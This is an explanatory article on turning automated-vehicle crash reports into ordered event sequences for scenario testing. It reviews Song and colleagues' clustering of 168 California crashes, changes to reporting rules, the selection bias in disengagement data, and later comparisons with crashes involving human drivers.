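# Using the seconds before a crash to build tests for automated vehicles

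## What a crash sequence is and why it might make a good test

An automated vehicle has a driving system that does the whole driving task while engaged, with or without a safety driver aboard. Companies have tested these vehicles on California's public roads since 2014, and state and federal rules require them to report crashes. Most researchers who use the reports have counted details such as where the crashes happened, at what speed, and which end of the car was damaged. A few have read each report as an ordered chain of events, because they think a chain that keeps recurring on the road would make a good test for future vehicles.

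At 17:16 on 1 July 2015, a vehicle ran into the back of a stationary Lexus that Google was testing in automated mode. The Lexus had minor damage to its rear bumper, and the other vehicle had substantial damage to its front end. The people in the Lexus suffered whiplash, and the other driver had minor neck and back injuries. Favarò, Nader and colleagues (2017), in *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, list this crash among the first 26 that companies reported in the state and attribute it to the other vehicle's manoeuvres.

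Without the date, the damage and the injuries, the crash of July 2015 consists of two events: the automated vehicle stops, and another vehicle hits it. An event is one action or one collision, and a crash sequence is the events of one crash in the order in which they happened, up to and including the collision. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021), in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, reduce the narrative of each crash to short phrases and replace each phrase with a label. S1 means that the automated vehicle stops, A1 that it accelerates or moves off, PR2 that a second road user passes it on the right, and X21 that the second road user hits it. In this notation, the July 2015 crash is S1-X21.

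Analysts can compare longer crashes by looking for shared sub-sequences, which are events that occur in the same order but not necessarily one right after another. Song and colleagues give the example of S1-PR2-X21 and S1-A1-PR2-X21. Both contain the sub-sequence S1-X21, because in both the automated vehicle stops at some point and gets hit later. Allowing gaps between events reveals similarities among crashes that differ in detail, but it can also mislead. In the longer example, the automated vehicle had started moving again before the collision, so a count of S1-X21 sub-sequences is not exactly a count of vehicles struck while stopped.

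### Scenarios and miles

A scenario describes the road, the conditions, the road users and their actions over time, and engineers use it to test a vehicle. They write scenarios at three levels of detail. An abstract scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the automated vehicle has stopped at a junction and the driver behind fails to stop". A logical scenario gives each parameter a range, such as an approach speed of 10 to 50 km/h and a starting gap of 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario gives each parameter one exact value, such as 32 km/h and 18 metres. Engineers can run only concrete scenarios in a simulator or on a track.

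Rao, Deosthale and colleagues (2021) use this layering in *An Approach for the Selection and Description of Elements Used to Define Driving Scenarios*, a report for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. They call the abstract level "functional", and Song and colleagues call it "semantic". A crash sequence belongs at that level because it specifies only who did what and in which order. Someone still has to supply the speeds, distances, road layout and weather.

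Whether a scenario is a fair test depends on the vehicle's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed the system to work. Under the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) rules of 2026, a company that wants to deploy automated vehicles must name the conditions they cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, and describe what the vehicle does when it encounters them. If an operator keeps a vehicle off snowy roads, a test in snow is mainly useful for checking whether the vehicle notices the snow and brings itself to a safe stop.

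An alternative to testing with crash sequences is to drive many miles and count the crashes. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a company must now log 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can get a driverless permit for an ordinary light vehicle. That distance provides little evidence about crash risk. Song and colleagues cite a rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles for US passenger cars in 2018, or 0.22 expected crashes in 50,000 miles. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, an average driver would have about an 80% chance of covering that distance without a crash (e<sup>−0.22</sup>), and a driver with twice the crash rate would have about a 64% chance.

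Much larger mileages do make it possible to tell good drivers from bad ones. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly. But a company can accumulate that many miles only after it has put many vehicles on the road, and the software changes along the way. Engineers also can't control real traffic, so they can't repeat a near miss on the road with the other car two metres closer.

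In a scenario test the engineer can do that as often as needed, but the result is only as good as the choice of scenarios. In *Pre-crash scenarios at road junctions*, Nitsche, Thomas and colleagues argue that testers need to know the most representative combinations of traffic situation and environment, since covering all of them is unrealistic.

Crashes are a natural source of tests, because each one proves that a situation occurs and can end badly. Rao and colleagues also draw on lists of behavioural competencies, which are things that an automated vehicle ought to be able to do whether or not anyone has yet crashed while doing them. Each source fills some of the other's gaps, since a situation that vehicles always handle well does not appear in a crash database.

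Automated vehicles had crashed too rarely to provide enough data when Nitsche and colleagues did their work, so they used crashes with human drivers, assuming that human drivers and automated vehicles face overlapping risks. They took 1,056 junction crashes from a British database of in-depth investigations made between 1999 and 2010. They sorted these into thirteen groups for T-junctions and six for crossroads, using the crashes' attributes but not the order of events.

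The assumption of overlap is reasonable up to a point. Nitsche and colleagues observe that automated vehicles will still meet blocked sight lines and other people's mistakes. They also expect automation to remove most crashes caused by a driver's distraction or misjudgement, and acknowledge that it may bring new risks. If so, old crashes would supply some tests that automated vehicles pass easily, and none for failures that only automated vehicles have. That is a good reason to use crashes of automated vehicles as soon as there are enough of them.

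### What the order adds

Crash databases usually sort collisions by manner, such as rear-end, sideswipe, broadside or head-on. The label "rear-end" records which parts of the vehicles made contact but not what the struck vehicle had been doing beforehand, which is most of what matters to a tester.

Three of the sequences that Song and colleagues extracted from California reports can end with the same dent in the same bumper, but each calls for a different test. In S1-X21, the automated vehicle stops and another road user hits it, as might happen in a queue. In D1-X21, the automated vehicle is slowing down (D1) when it is hit, and it would help to know how hard it was braking and why. In S1-A1-S1-X21, it stops, sets off, and stops again, and a driver waiting behind could easily have taken the start as a signal to go.

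Knowing a vehicle's state at the moment of impact helps only a little. Favarò and colleagues record whether the vehicles in each crash were moving or stopped. On 26 October 2016, one of Google's own prototypes was moving in automated mode when another vehicle damaged its rear hatch, but "moving" could mean cruising, slowing for a pedestrian or edging out of a side street.

The order of two events can change what they mean. If a vehicle decelerates before a disengagement (the switch from automated to manual driving), the automated system did the braking, and the safety driver may have taken over because of it. If the disengagement comes first, a human was driving when the vehicle slowed. A table with one column for "disengaged" and another for "decelerated" would show the two crashes as identical.

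This idea is older than automated vehicles. The Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents, published in 1979, traced half of about 2,000 crashes to more than one factor, which is a problem for any scheme that gives each crash a single cause. In 2007 NHTSA published a typology of pre-crash scenarios for crash-avoidance research, which classifies each crash by the situation just before it. The version that Rao and colleagues use has 36 types and divides rear-end crashes by whether the vehicle in front was stopped, slowing, accelerating or moving steadily. This is a large improvement on a single "rear-end" category, but it still describes only one moment. A car that has waited a minute at a red light is classified as a stopped lead vehicle, and so is a car that has just stopped for the second time in five seconds.

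In 2011 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates transport accidents, recommended that national crash databases include the sequence of events in each crash. In 2016 Wu and colleagues analysed such sequences using a method from genetics, where researchers compare two stretches of DNA by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Social scientists had already adopted the method. Wu and colleagues used it to group crashes with similar sequences in the federal database of fatal crashes, and modelled how severe the crashes were. In 2021 Song and colleagues applied the approach to automated vehicles and found that the most representative pattern was a collision after the automated vehicle had stopped.

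### Who has to report what

Two reporting systems supply most of the public record of automated vehicle crashes in the United States. California's is the older. From September 2014 until April 2026, the California Code of Regulations gave a company testing automated vehicles ten days to send the DMV a form, OL 316, after any collision that caused an injury, a death or any amount of property damage. Companies reported the number of vehicles, whether each was moving or stopped, the injuries and the damage, and described the collision in their own words. They did not have to list the events in order, and the DMV offered no guidance on how to do so, so Song and colleagues had to work out the sequences from the written descriptions.

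NHTSA has run the federal reporting system since 2021 under a Standing General Order. Each company on the agency's list must report crashes on public roads in which the automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Because of the 30-second window, companies must also report crashes in which the system handed over control, or the safety driver took over, just before the impact. The California State Assembly's June 2026 paper gives a total of 927 reported crashes for the preceding twelve months.

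The version now in force is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A company has five days to report a crash if:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment;
- any vehicle involved struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist;
- an air bag went off in any of the vehicles;
- any of the vehicles needed a tow.

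The company must report a crash with none of these features by the fifteenth of the following month if it expects more than $1,000 in property damage. If it expects $1,000 or less, it must report the crash only if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or an object.

The rules now leave out low-damage crashes in which another road user hits the automated vehicle. NHTSA's May 2026 notice lists the damage threshold among several changes that streamline reporting, and it makes sense as a way to reduce paperwork. But it is a loss for the study of crash sequences, because a light knock from behind is a typical way for a stationary automated vehicle to be hit. The table by Favarò and colleagues includes two such cases, on 27 April and 4 June 2015, in which a moving vehicle ran into a stopped Google Lexus without damaging either vehicle or injuring anyone.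 Google reported both at the time but would not have to today.

California has since adopted the same filter. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires companies to follow the federal pattern when reporting collisions from 28 April 2026, whether they are testing with a driver, testing without one or running a commercial service. This replaces OL 316, which covered only vehicles on test permits. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the California DMV will continue to apply the June 2025 version within the state.

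The same reform ended disengagement reports, according to the California State Assembly. Companies must still report takeovers that follow a system failure, but they no longer file a separate report when a safety driver takes over purely out of caution. They must also report hard braking by test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as hard if the deceleration stays above 5 m/s² for at least half a second and reduces the speed by at least 3 m/s. These braking reports may be valuable for studying rear-end crashes, because they also name the type of object the system was reacting to.

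A researcher who counts crashes across these dates should therefore expect fewer vehicles struck while stopped, even if nothing has changed on the road. Companies may also claim the narrative in a federal report as confidential business information, and if the claim is properly made, NHTSA redacts those passages before publishing the report. Without a narrative, researchers usually can't extract a crash sequence.

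### Order without timing

Even a full narrative seldom includes times. Song and colleagues worked out the order of events from the wording of each report, which generally doesn't show how much time passed between them. The label S1-X21 fits both a vehicle hit one second after it stopped and a vehicle hit after a minute at a red light. The way the automated vehicle braked may have had a good deal to do with the first crash, but it can hardly matter in the second. When the only source is a written report, "the seconds before a crash" are mostly inferred.

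The exception is a crash in which a device recorded the motion. Many cars have event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed and braking around an impact, and automated vehicles can store far more. California DMV rules require a deployed automated vehicle to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company to keep the data for three years. The DMV may ask for the vehicle's speed and acceleration, the system's braking and steering commands, the distance to the other road user, and camera footage. The company supplies these only on request, as a supplement to the ordinary crash report. In 2021, Song and colleagues urged federal and state agencies to make companies share detailed event-level data with safety researchers, who otherwise have to work from a paragraph or two written by the company.

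## The 2021 study of 168 California crash reports

Song and colleagues started with the 233 collision reports that companies had filed in California by the end of 2019. They excluded crashes in which a person drove throughout, leaving 168 in which the automated system was driving until the collision or until a disengagement before it. The number of these crashes rose from 9 in 2015 to 73 in 2019. Most of the increase probably reflects more driving, since 2019 accounted for 43% of both the crashes and the test miles.

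The sample is not very varied for its size. Waymo and Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, reported 158 of the 168 crashes. All but nine of the crashes in the sample happened in San Francisco, Mountain View or Palo Alto, and nearly three quarters happened at intersections. Rear-end collisions accounted for 112 of the crashes. Most crashes were minor, and only 20 caused any injury.

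The companies had driven about six million test miles, or 28 crashes per million miles. That is more than six times the rate for American passenger cars, but this doesn't show that the automated vehicles were more dangerous, because companies had to report every scrape, while the passenger-car rate includes only crashes known to the police. Safety drivers also intervened in some of the crashes, so the rate doesn't describe the automated system alone. Cruise's rate of 67 was more than four times Waymo's 15, but Cruise did most of its testing in San Francisco and Waymo in suburban Santa Clara County.

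### Coding the events

One author did all the coding and gave phrases with nearly the same meaning the same label. V2, for example, covers a second road user running either a stop sign or a red light. Of the 35 resulting labels, 14 are for actions of the automated vehicle, 14 for those of the second road user or an object, and 7 for those of a third party. The 168 sequences contain 497 events, with two to five in each crash.

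Having one coder helps keep the labels consistent, but without a second, nobody can tell how often another reader would have chosen differently, and some of the choices matter. According to the summary of the reports, the automated vehicle was yielding to someone in 59 of the crashes, but only 15 sequences contain the label Y, for "yields". In the other 44, the coder presumably recorded how the vehicle yielded, such as by stopping (S1) or slowing down (D1). A vehicle that stops for a pedestrian and gets hit from behind could therefore be coded as S1-X21 or Y-X21, depending on the report's wording and the coder's judgement.

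### Which events recur

The simplest part of the analysis counts the crashes that contain each sub-sequence. The most common is a single event, X21, in which another road user hits the automated vehicle. It occurs in 155 crashes (92%). The automated vehicle stopped in 71 crashes (42%), and in 68 (40%) another road user hit it after it stopped. "Stops, then hit" is the most common sub-sequence with more than one event, and the authors present this finding first.

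Because sub-sequences allow gaps, some of these 68 vehicles were no longer standing still at the time of the collision. Song and colleagues list every sequence, and in 11 of the 68, the automated vehicle had moved off again or begun a turn before the collision. In the remaining 57, or 34% of all crashes, stopping was the last thing it did. The sequence S1-X21, with no other event, accounts for 38 crashes, nearly a quarter of the sample.

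The count of 57 vehicles struck while stopped may be slightly too low. In two more crashes, labelled separately as X01, a person or an object made contact with a stopped vehicle. The reports describe the automated vehicle as stopped in 69 crashes altogether, so some of the vehicles that the coder labelled as yielding may also have been stationary. Overall, the automated vehicle was stationary in roughly a third to two fifths of the crashes.

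Two other patterns were about half as common as "stops, then hit". In 36 crashes, another road user hit the automated vehicle after it had accelerated or moved off, and in 32, after it had slowed down. Song and colleagues suggest that the vehicle may have done something other road users did not expect. Two of them have continued to work on this problem, most recently in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* (2026), with Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues.

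The automated vehicle struck something in only ten crashes. In nine of them, a disengagement came first, so a person had taken over or was taking over at the time of impact. In the tenth, a vehicle still in automated mode stopped, then merged left and hit another road user. Testers can learn very little from this sample about how an automated system might drive into something, partly because safety drivers were there to take over when a collision looked likely.

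### Disengagements

Song and colleagues also calculated how often one event comes directly after another. The transition probability from event A to event B is the number of times that B comes immediately after A, divided by the number of times that A occurs:

p(A→B) = n(AB) / n(A)

The probability linking two events depends on which event it is calculated from. The automated vehicle decelerated 32 times, and a disengagement came next in 14 cases, so the probability of going from deceleration to disengagement is 44%. There were 41 disengagements in all, so the probability that a disengagement had a deceleration directly before it is 34%. Some of the published probabilities rest on very few events. For example, the published probability that a disengagement follows a deceleration by a second road user is 100%, but there was only one such deceleration.

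The study's best-known transition is from disengagement to collision. In 28 of 41 cases (68%), a collision immediately followed the disengagement. Another road user hit the automated vehicle in 21 of these, and the automated vehicle hit another road user in four and an object in three. The study concludes that most of the disengagements left the safety driver too little time to do anything else.

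This is true of the 41 disengagements in the sample, but it doesn't show how dangerous disengagements are in general, because all 41 come from crash reports. A safety driver who took over and avoided a collision had no crash to report, so the sample contains only the takeovers that failed. Song and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that none of the disengagements they studied could have prevented a collision.

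Earlier data show how much this selection matters. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues) counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents in California reports from September 2014 to November 2016, or one accident for every 127 disengagements (0.8%). *Autonomous vehicles’ disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) used reports up to 2017 and found one for every 178 (just under 0.6%). If 0.8% of disengagements end in a crash, and the crash follows immediately in 68% of those cases, then about 0.5% of disengagements lead immediately to a crash.

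Even 0.8% is probably too high, because the 42 crashes appear to be all those in the data, including any that didn't follow a disengagement. Song and colleagues cite a figure that 23% of crashes in that period involved a disengagement. That would be about ten of the 42, or 0.2% of the disengagements.

The average also combines companies with very different records. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz reported 64% of the disengagements in this data set and no accidents. Waymo and Cruise, which dominate the 2021 sample, had roughly one accident for every 18 to 20 disengagements. If 23% of their accidents involved a disengagement, a little over 1% of their disengagements ended in a crash. So "under 1%" is right for the pooled data but may be slightly too low for these two companies, though the great majority of their takeovers still ended safely.

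Even among crashes, the 68% for disengagement is unremarkable. Every sequence ends in a collision and most are two or three events long, so any event has a good chance of being the last before the impact. Across the published sequences, 168 of the 328 non-collision events (51%) come directly before a collision. The figure is 62% for stopping and 67% for yielding.

Selection may also affect the recorded causes of disengagements. When Song and colleagues matched the crashes to the companies' disengagement reports, they found that 19 of the 41 disengagements were precautions by the safety driver and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user. Three followed an unwanted movement by the vehicle, two were planned, and one was an operator's error. None came from a fault in perception, hardware or software. Yet a study they cite, by Boggs and colleagues, attributes 89% of California disengagements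 in general to system problems. A software module that freezes on an empty road causes a disengagement but usually no crash, so it would rarely appear in a sample of crashes.

Part of that contrast comes from researchers classifying the same words differently. Waymo often logged the cause of a disengagement as "a recklessly behaving road user". Song and colleagues have a category for reckless road users, while Banerjee and colleagues count it as a failure of the machine-learning system to cope with its surroundings.

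One crash that Banerjee and colleagues describe shows why they do this. A Waymo prototype in Mountain View slowed for a right turn, stopped, and then crept towards the intersection to give its sensors a better view of the traffic. The driver behind, who had also stopped, took this to mean the prototype was completing its turn and drove into the back of it. The log lists a reckless road user as the cause. Banerjee and colleagues accept that the driver behind was legally at fault but argue that the automated vehicle bore a significant share of the responsibility because its behaviour was hard to anticipate.

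To find out what disengagements achieve, researchers need data on the ones that did not end in a crash. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) provides some of this data. Waymo's researchers simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, and reported the simulated contacts together with the real ones. They also counted every exit from automated mode as a disengagement, whereas the California rules covered only certain safety-relevant ones. Under this broader definition, an even smaller share of disengagements would end in a crash.

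### How far apart two crashes are

To sort whole sequences into types, Song and colleagues measured the edit distance between each pair. This is the lowest total penalty for the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other. The Needleman-Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed to compare proteins, finds this distance without trying every possible series of edits. It fills in a grid with one sequence down the side and the other along the top.

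The grid below compares "stop, struck" (S1-X21) with "stop, accelerate, stop, struck" (S1-A1-S1-X21), at a cost of 1 for each edit.

| | start | S1 | A1 | S1 | X21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **S1** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **X21** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each cell gives the lowest cost of turning the first part of the shorter sequence, down to that row, into the first part of the longer one, up to that column. The top row contains only insertions and the left-hand column only deletions. For every other cell, the algorithm works out three values and keeps the lowest:

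- the cell to the left, plus the cost of an insertion;
- the cell above, plus the cost of a deletion;
- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus the cost of a substitution, or plus nothing if the two labels match.

The bottom right-hand cell is the distance between the sequences. Here it is 2, for inserting "accelerate" and the second "stop".

The paper's pseudocode keeps the highest of the three values instead of the lowest. Followed literally, it would always give the combined length of the two sequences, so "stop, struck" would be at a distance of 4 from itself. The published clusters clearly depend on more than length, so the error is almost certainly in the write-up, not the analysis. It may come from the original version of the algorithm, which maximizes similarity instead of minimizing distance.

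How much each edit counts has more influence on the results. If every edit counts as 1, "stop, struck" is 1 step from "accelerate, struck", by one substitution, and 2 steps from "stop, accelerate, stop, struck". By this measure, a crash in which the vehicle had stopped is more like one in which it was pulling away than one in which it stopped, moved a little and stopped again. Most test designers would probably say the opposite.

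If a substitution counts as 2, the same as a deletion plus an insertion, both distances are 2. The comparison then depends on how many events the sequences share in the same order and how many are left over. If a substitution counts as 1, sequences of the same length are more likely to be grouped together even when they describe different actions.

It isn't entirely clear which substitution cost produced the published clusters. The paper gives it as 1. The doctoral dissertation *Traffic Crash Patterns and Causations based on Sequence of Events* (Song, 2021) includes the study as a chapter and gives the cost as 1 in that chapter but as 2 in the chapter on method.

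The difference would matter for crashes on the border between two types, such as the four with the sequence "decelerate, struck". These are 1 step from "decelerate, disengage, struck" at either cost. If a substitution costs 1, they are also 1 step from "stop, struck" and could reasonably go into either group. If it costs 2, they are clearly closer to the other decelerations, where Song and colleagues put them. For other crashes, the cost makes no difference. For example, "stop, accelerate, struck" is always 1 step from both "stop, struck" and "accelerate, struck".

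Whichever cost they used, the measure treats all pairs of different labels as equally far apart, so it can't reflect that slowing down is more like stopping than like accelerating. In the dissertation, Song considers several ways of varying the cost. One lowers the cost of a substitution when the two events often follow each other, but Song doubts that it suits crashes, because braking often comes just before a collision and the two events aren't alike. Song then compares five measures on 2,676 single-vehicle crashes on interstate highways and prefers plain edit distance, which gave good clusters and needed little computing.

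### Seven clusters

Song and colleagues calculated the distance between every pair of the 168 crashes, 14,028 pairs in all. They then used the k-medoids algorithm to sort the crashes into k clusters. The algorithm picks k crashes as centres, or medoids, and assigns each of the other crashes to the nearest centre. It then tries replacing the centres with other crashes, keeps any swap that reduces the total distance between crashes and their centres, and stops when no swap reduces it further. Each centre is a real crash, which suits these data because actions such as "stops" and "turns left" cannot be averaged.

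The researcher has to choose k. Song and colleagues tried every value from 2 to 10 and compared the results by silhouette width:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a crash's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A crash with a = 1 and b = 2 scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the crash would fit about as well in the other cluster, and a negative score means it would fit better there.

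The authors wanted a high average width, a width above 0.1 for each cluster, and a small number of clusters. With three, four, five or six clusters, at least one cluster had a width of 0.1 or less. Seven clusters gave an average of 0.42, and the weakest cluster had a width of 0.14. Ten clusters gave a higher average, 0.45, and the average was still rising at the end of the range, but the authors chose seven, partly because a short list is easier to interpret.

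An average of 0.42 means that the clusters are real but loose. For a crash with that score, the members of its own cluster are 58% as far away as those of the next nearest cluster. At 0.14 they are 86% as far away, which is hardly any separation. The study doesn't report whether the same seven clusters would appear with a different sample or coder.

The table lists the clusters, what the authors called them, and the patterns they chose as representative. The counts of rear-end collisions and injuries come from Song's dissertation.

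| Cluster | Representative pattern | Crashes | Rear-end collisions | With a disengagement | With an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | S1-X21 | 57 (34%) | 44 | 1 | 7 |
| Disengage-Deceleration | D1-DG | 35 (21%) | 19 | 25 | 7 |
| Moving-Unexpected | A1-X21 | 31 (18%) | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Yield | Y-X21 | 15 (9%) | 14 | 4 | 0 |
| Hesitation | S1-A1-S1 | 13 (8%) | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Hit Others | DG-X10, DG-X12 | 9 (5%) | 1 | 9 | 0 |
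| Left Turn | L1-X21 | 8 (5%) | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In the Stop cluster, the automated vehicle stops and, in nearly every case, another road user hits it. Two thirds of these crashes follow the basic sequence S1-X21. In most of the others, the second road user was passing the automated vehicle or merging when the two made contact, which helps explain why eight of the 57 crashes were sideswipes.

In a typical Disengage-Deceleration crash, the automated vehicle slows down, the safety driver takes over (DG), and another road user hits the vehicle. Despite the name, ten of the 35 crashes in this group involved no disengagement. Banerjee and colleagues describe a similar crash, in which a Waymo prototype had decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop, so the safety driver took control as a precaution. With one car in front and another changing lanes behind, the driver could do little except brake,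 and the car behind hit the prototype.

The Moving-Unexpected cluster is the most varied. The automated vehicle is usually setting off, driving ahead or turning right when another road user merges, turns or passes and hits it. In the Yield cluster, the automated vehicle gives way to someone and gets hit, nearly always from behind. In the Hesitation cluster, the automated vehicle stops and starts again, and sometimes stops a second time, much as the prototype did at the Mountain View intersection. In five of the eight Left Turn crashes, both the automated vehicle and the other road user turned left. The Hit Others cluster contains the nine crashes in which the automated vehicle struck a road user or an object after a disengagement.

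The Stop cluster and the set of crashes in which the automated vehicle's last action was to stop each contain 57 crashes, but only 52 crashes are in both. Of the five crashes in which the vehicle stopped last but which are outside the Stop cluster, four are in Hesitation because the vehicle had stopped, started and stopped again. In the fifth, which is in Moving-Unexpected, the automated vehicle sets off, a third vehicle passes and merges, the automated vehicle stops, and another road user hits it. That sequence is equally close to "stop, struck" and "accelerate, struck" in edit distance, at three deletions from each. Someone building tests for stationary vehicles should select crashes by their sequence rather than their cluster.

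Two earlier studies had grouped nearly the same reports without using the order of events. According to Song and colleagues, Das and colleagues grouped 151 crashes by the boxes on the form. Of their six clusters, three held crashes with unknown values in several boxes, and a fourth held a single outlier. It would be hard to build a test from any of these four. Alambeigi and colleagues grouped 167 crashes by the wording of the narratives, and one of their five themes was a rear-end crash with a vehicle stopped at an intersection. So analyzing the text alone could find the most common type of crash. The sequences mainly add the distinction between stopping once, stopping twice, and slowing down before a takeover.

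### Severity, place and year

Song and colleagues next used chi-square tests to check whether the clusters differ in other ways. These tests compare the actual counts with those expected if, for example, cluster and injury were unrelated.

The study found no significant link between a crash's cluster and its severity. People suffered injuries in 20% of the Disengage-Deceleration crashes and 12% of the Stop crashes, but differences as large as those across the seven clusters would arise by chance about half the time (p = 0.47). A second test compared the five clusters that had injuries, combined into one group, with the two that had none. It gave p = 0.08, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. This result makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the groups were chosen after seeing which clusters had injuries. With only 20 injury crashes, the study could have detected only a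 large difference.

The abstract states that the clusters are significantly associated with crash outcomes. This holds for the manner of collision (p < 0.005), though some of that association comes from how the labels are defined. A crash in which the vehicle hits an object gets the label X10, and all three crashes with that label ended up in Hit Others.

The clusters also differed by type of location (p < 0.005). Hesitation and Left Turn crashes happened only at intersections, which is useful when choosing a road layout for a test. The clusters did not differ significantly between day and night (p = 0.16), although all the Hesitation crashes with a known time happened in daylight.

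The mix of clusters changed from year to year (p = 0.01). Song and colleagues attribute this to developing technology and recommend updating the test patterns as new crashes come in. But the mix of companies changed too. Cruise had 14 of the 42 accidents that Banerjee and colleagues counted up to late 2016, and 95 of the 168 in the full sample, most of which happened later. The change in clusters could therefore reflect different streets and a different company's driving style, as well as better software. The counts are also small for this kind of test, with 168 crashes spread over 35 combinations of cluster and year, and only nine crashes in 2015.

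### The proposed test framework

Song and colleagues end with a proposal for using the sequences in safety tests. It has four steps:

1. The tester chooses a type of road from the vehicle's operational design domain, such as an intersection, and reproduces its design in as much detail as possible.
2. The tester sets the time of day, the lighting and the weather.
3. The tester adds the automated vehicle and the other road users, and uses a crash pattern to decide where and when each of them appears and how they interact.
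4. The tester runs the scenario repeatedly and records whether there is a crash and, if so, its type and severity. Measures of near misses can stand in for crashes.

The authors did not build or run any scenarios. They suggest that testers take the missing speeds, distances and timings from field tests or from studies that record ordinary driving. The patterns could also guide that data collection by showing which situations to look for.

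They also say the framework covers the four things that Koopman and Fratrik, two specialists in automated vehicle safety, want any evaluation to address: the operational design domain, detecting and responding to objects and events, manoeuvres, and fault management. The claim about faults is hard to accept, because none of the 41 disengagements in the sample came from a system fault. A tester who wants to know how the vehicle handles a sensor failure would have to find that scenario elsewhere.

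The fourth step is also hard to apply to the most common pattern, S1-X21. The automated vehicle has already stopped, so whether a crash happens depends mostly on how the tester has programmed the driver behind.

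## Larger samples and a comparison with human drivers

The 2021 sample was too small to show much about the rarer crash types, such as Left Turn, which had eight crashes. Song and colleagues also did not compare the vehicles with human drivers. Andriola and colleagues address both problems with 555 automated-vehicle crashes and 39,270 crash records from human drivers. They combined California's reports from 2014 to 2023 with the federal reports from 2021 to 2023 and removed duplicates and crashes in manual mode. They kept only Waymo and Cruise to limit differences in how companies write their narratives.

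The human crashes come from the Crash Report Sampling System, NHTSA's national sample of crashes reported to the police. Andriola and colleagues used the records from 2016 to 2021 for urban areas in the western states. Each record stands for many similar crashes, so together the records represent about 4.7 million crashes.

The study clustered the two sets separately, using the 2021 method with a substitution cost of 2. The average silhouette width was highest with 13 clusters for the automated vehicles and 16 for the human drivers. The study then matched clusters that described similar situations, which gave twelve contexts. The shares below are calculated from its published counts for each cluster.

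| Context | Automated vehicles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting an object, pedestrian or cyclist | 41 (7%) | 14% |
| Hitting a parked vehicle | 17 (3%) | 17% |
| Mixed or unclear contact | 86 (15%) | 8% |
| Right turn | 34 (6%) | 2% |
| Left turn | 42 (8%) | 14% |
| Vehicle in front slowing | 68 (12%) | 6% |
| Vehicle in front stopped | 106 (19%) | 21% |
| Crossing paths | 36 (6%) | 9% |
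| Lane change | 61 (11%) | 10% |
| Rear-end crash after a vehicle cuts in ahead | 22 (4%) | no cluster |
| Both vehicles stopped, then the rear one moves | 31 (6%) | no cluster |
| Passing on a narrow street | 11 (2%) | no cluster |

The last three contexts form clusters only in the automated data. In the first, another vehicle changes lanes in front of the automated vehicle, which brakes, and a third vehicle hits it from behind. In the second, both vehicles are waiting, often at a red light, and the driver behind rolls into the vehicle in front. In the third, the automated vehicle stops on a narrow street to let an oncoming vehicle pass, and the oncoming vehicle scrapes its side. Human drivers have crashes like these too, but Andriola and colleagues explain that they are too rare in the human data, and too varied in their details, to form their own clusters.

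The shares for a stopped vehicle in front are nearly equal, but the vehicles' roles in those crashes differ. When one human driver runs into another, the human column includes both drivers. In the automated column, the automated vehicle is nearly always the one in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

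### Intersections and turns

The largest difference is in location, with 68.5% of the automated-vehicle crashes happening at intersections, compared with 34.9% of the crashes of human-driven vehicles. Andriola and colleagues conclude that intersections are much more challenging for automated vehicles. But Waymo and Cruise did most of their driving on dense city streets, with an intersection every hundred metres or so, while the filters for the human crashes do not exclude freeways. Collision Repair Mag reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, excluded freeways from a similar comparison because Waymo did not operate on them during the study period.

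"At an intersection" also covers both crashes in the middle of an intersection and crashes on the roads leading up to it, which are very different situations. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Tongji University in Shanghai, counts them separately. It uses 322 California crashes from April 2018 to January 2024, each involving an automated vehicle in automated mode and one other party. About 51% happened on the approach to an intersection and 11% in the middle.

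Li and colleagues then sorted the crashes using the 2019 revision of NHTSA's pre-crash typology. They wrote rules that use coded fields to assign each crash a type, and the rules agreed with manual classification in 98.1% of cases. In 105 crashes (32.6%), the vehicle in front had stopped. In another 38, the driver behind was making a manoeuvre such as a lane change, and in 35, the vehicle in front was slowing down. Only 17 crashes (5.3%) involved vehicles on crossing or turning paths, although 62% of all the crashes happened in intersection areas. So the main difficulty at intersections seems to be queueing and waiting with human drivers behind. However, about 40% of the 17 crossing or turning crashes caused moderate or severe damage, compared with 17% of all 322 crashes.

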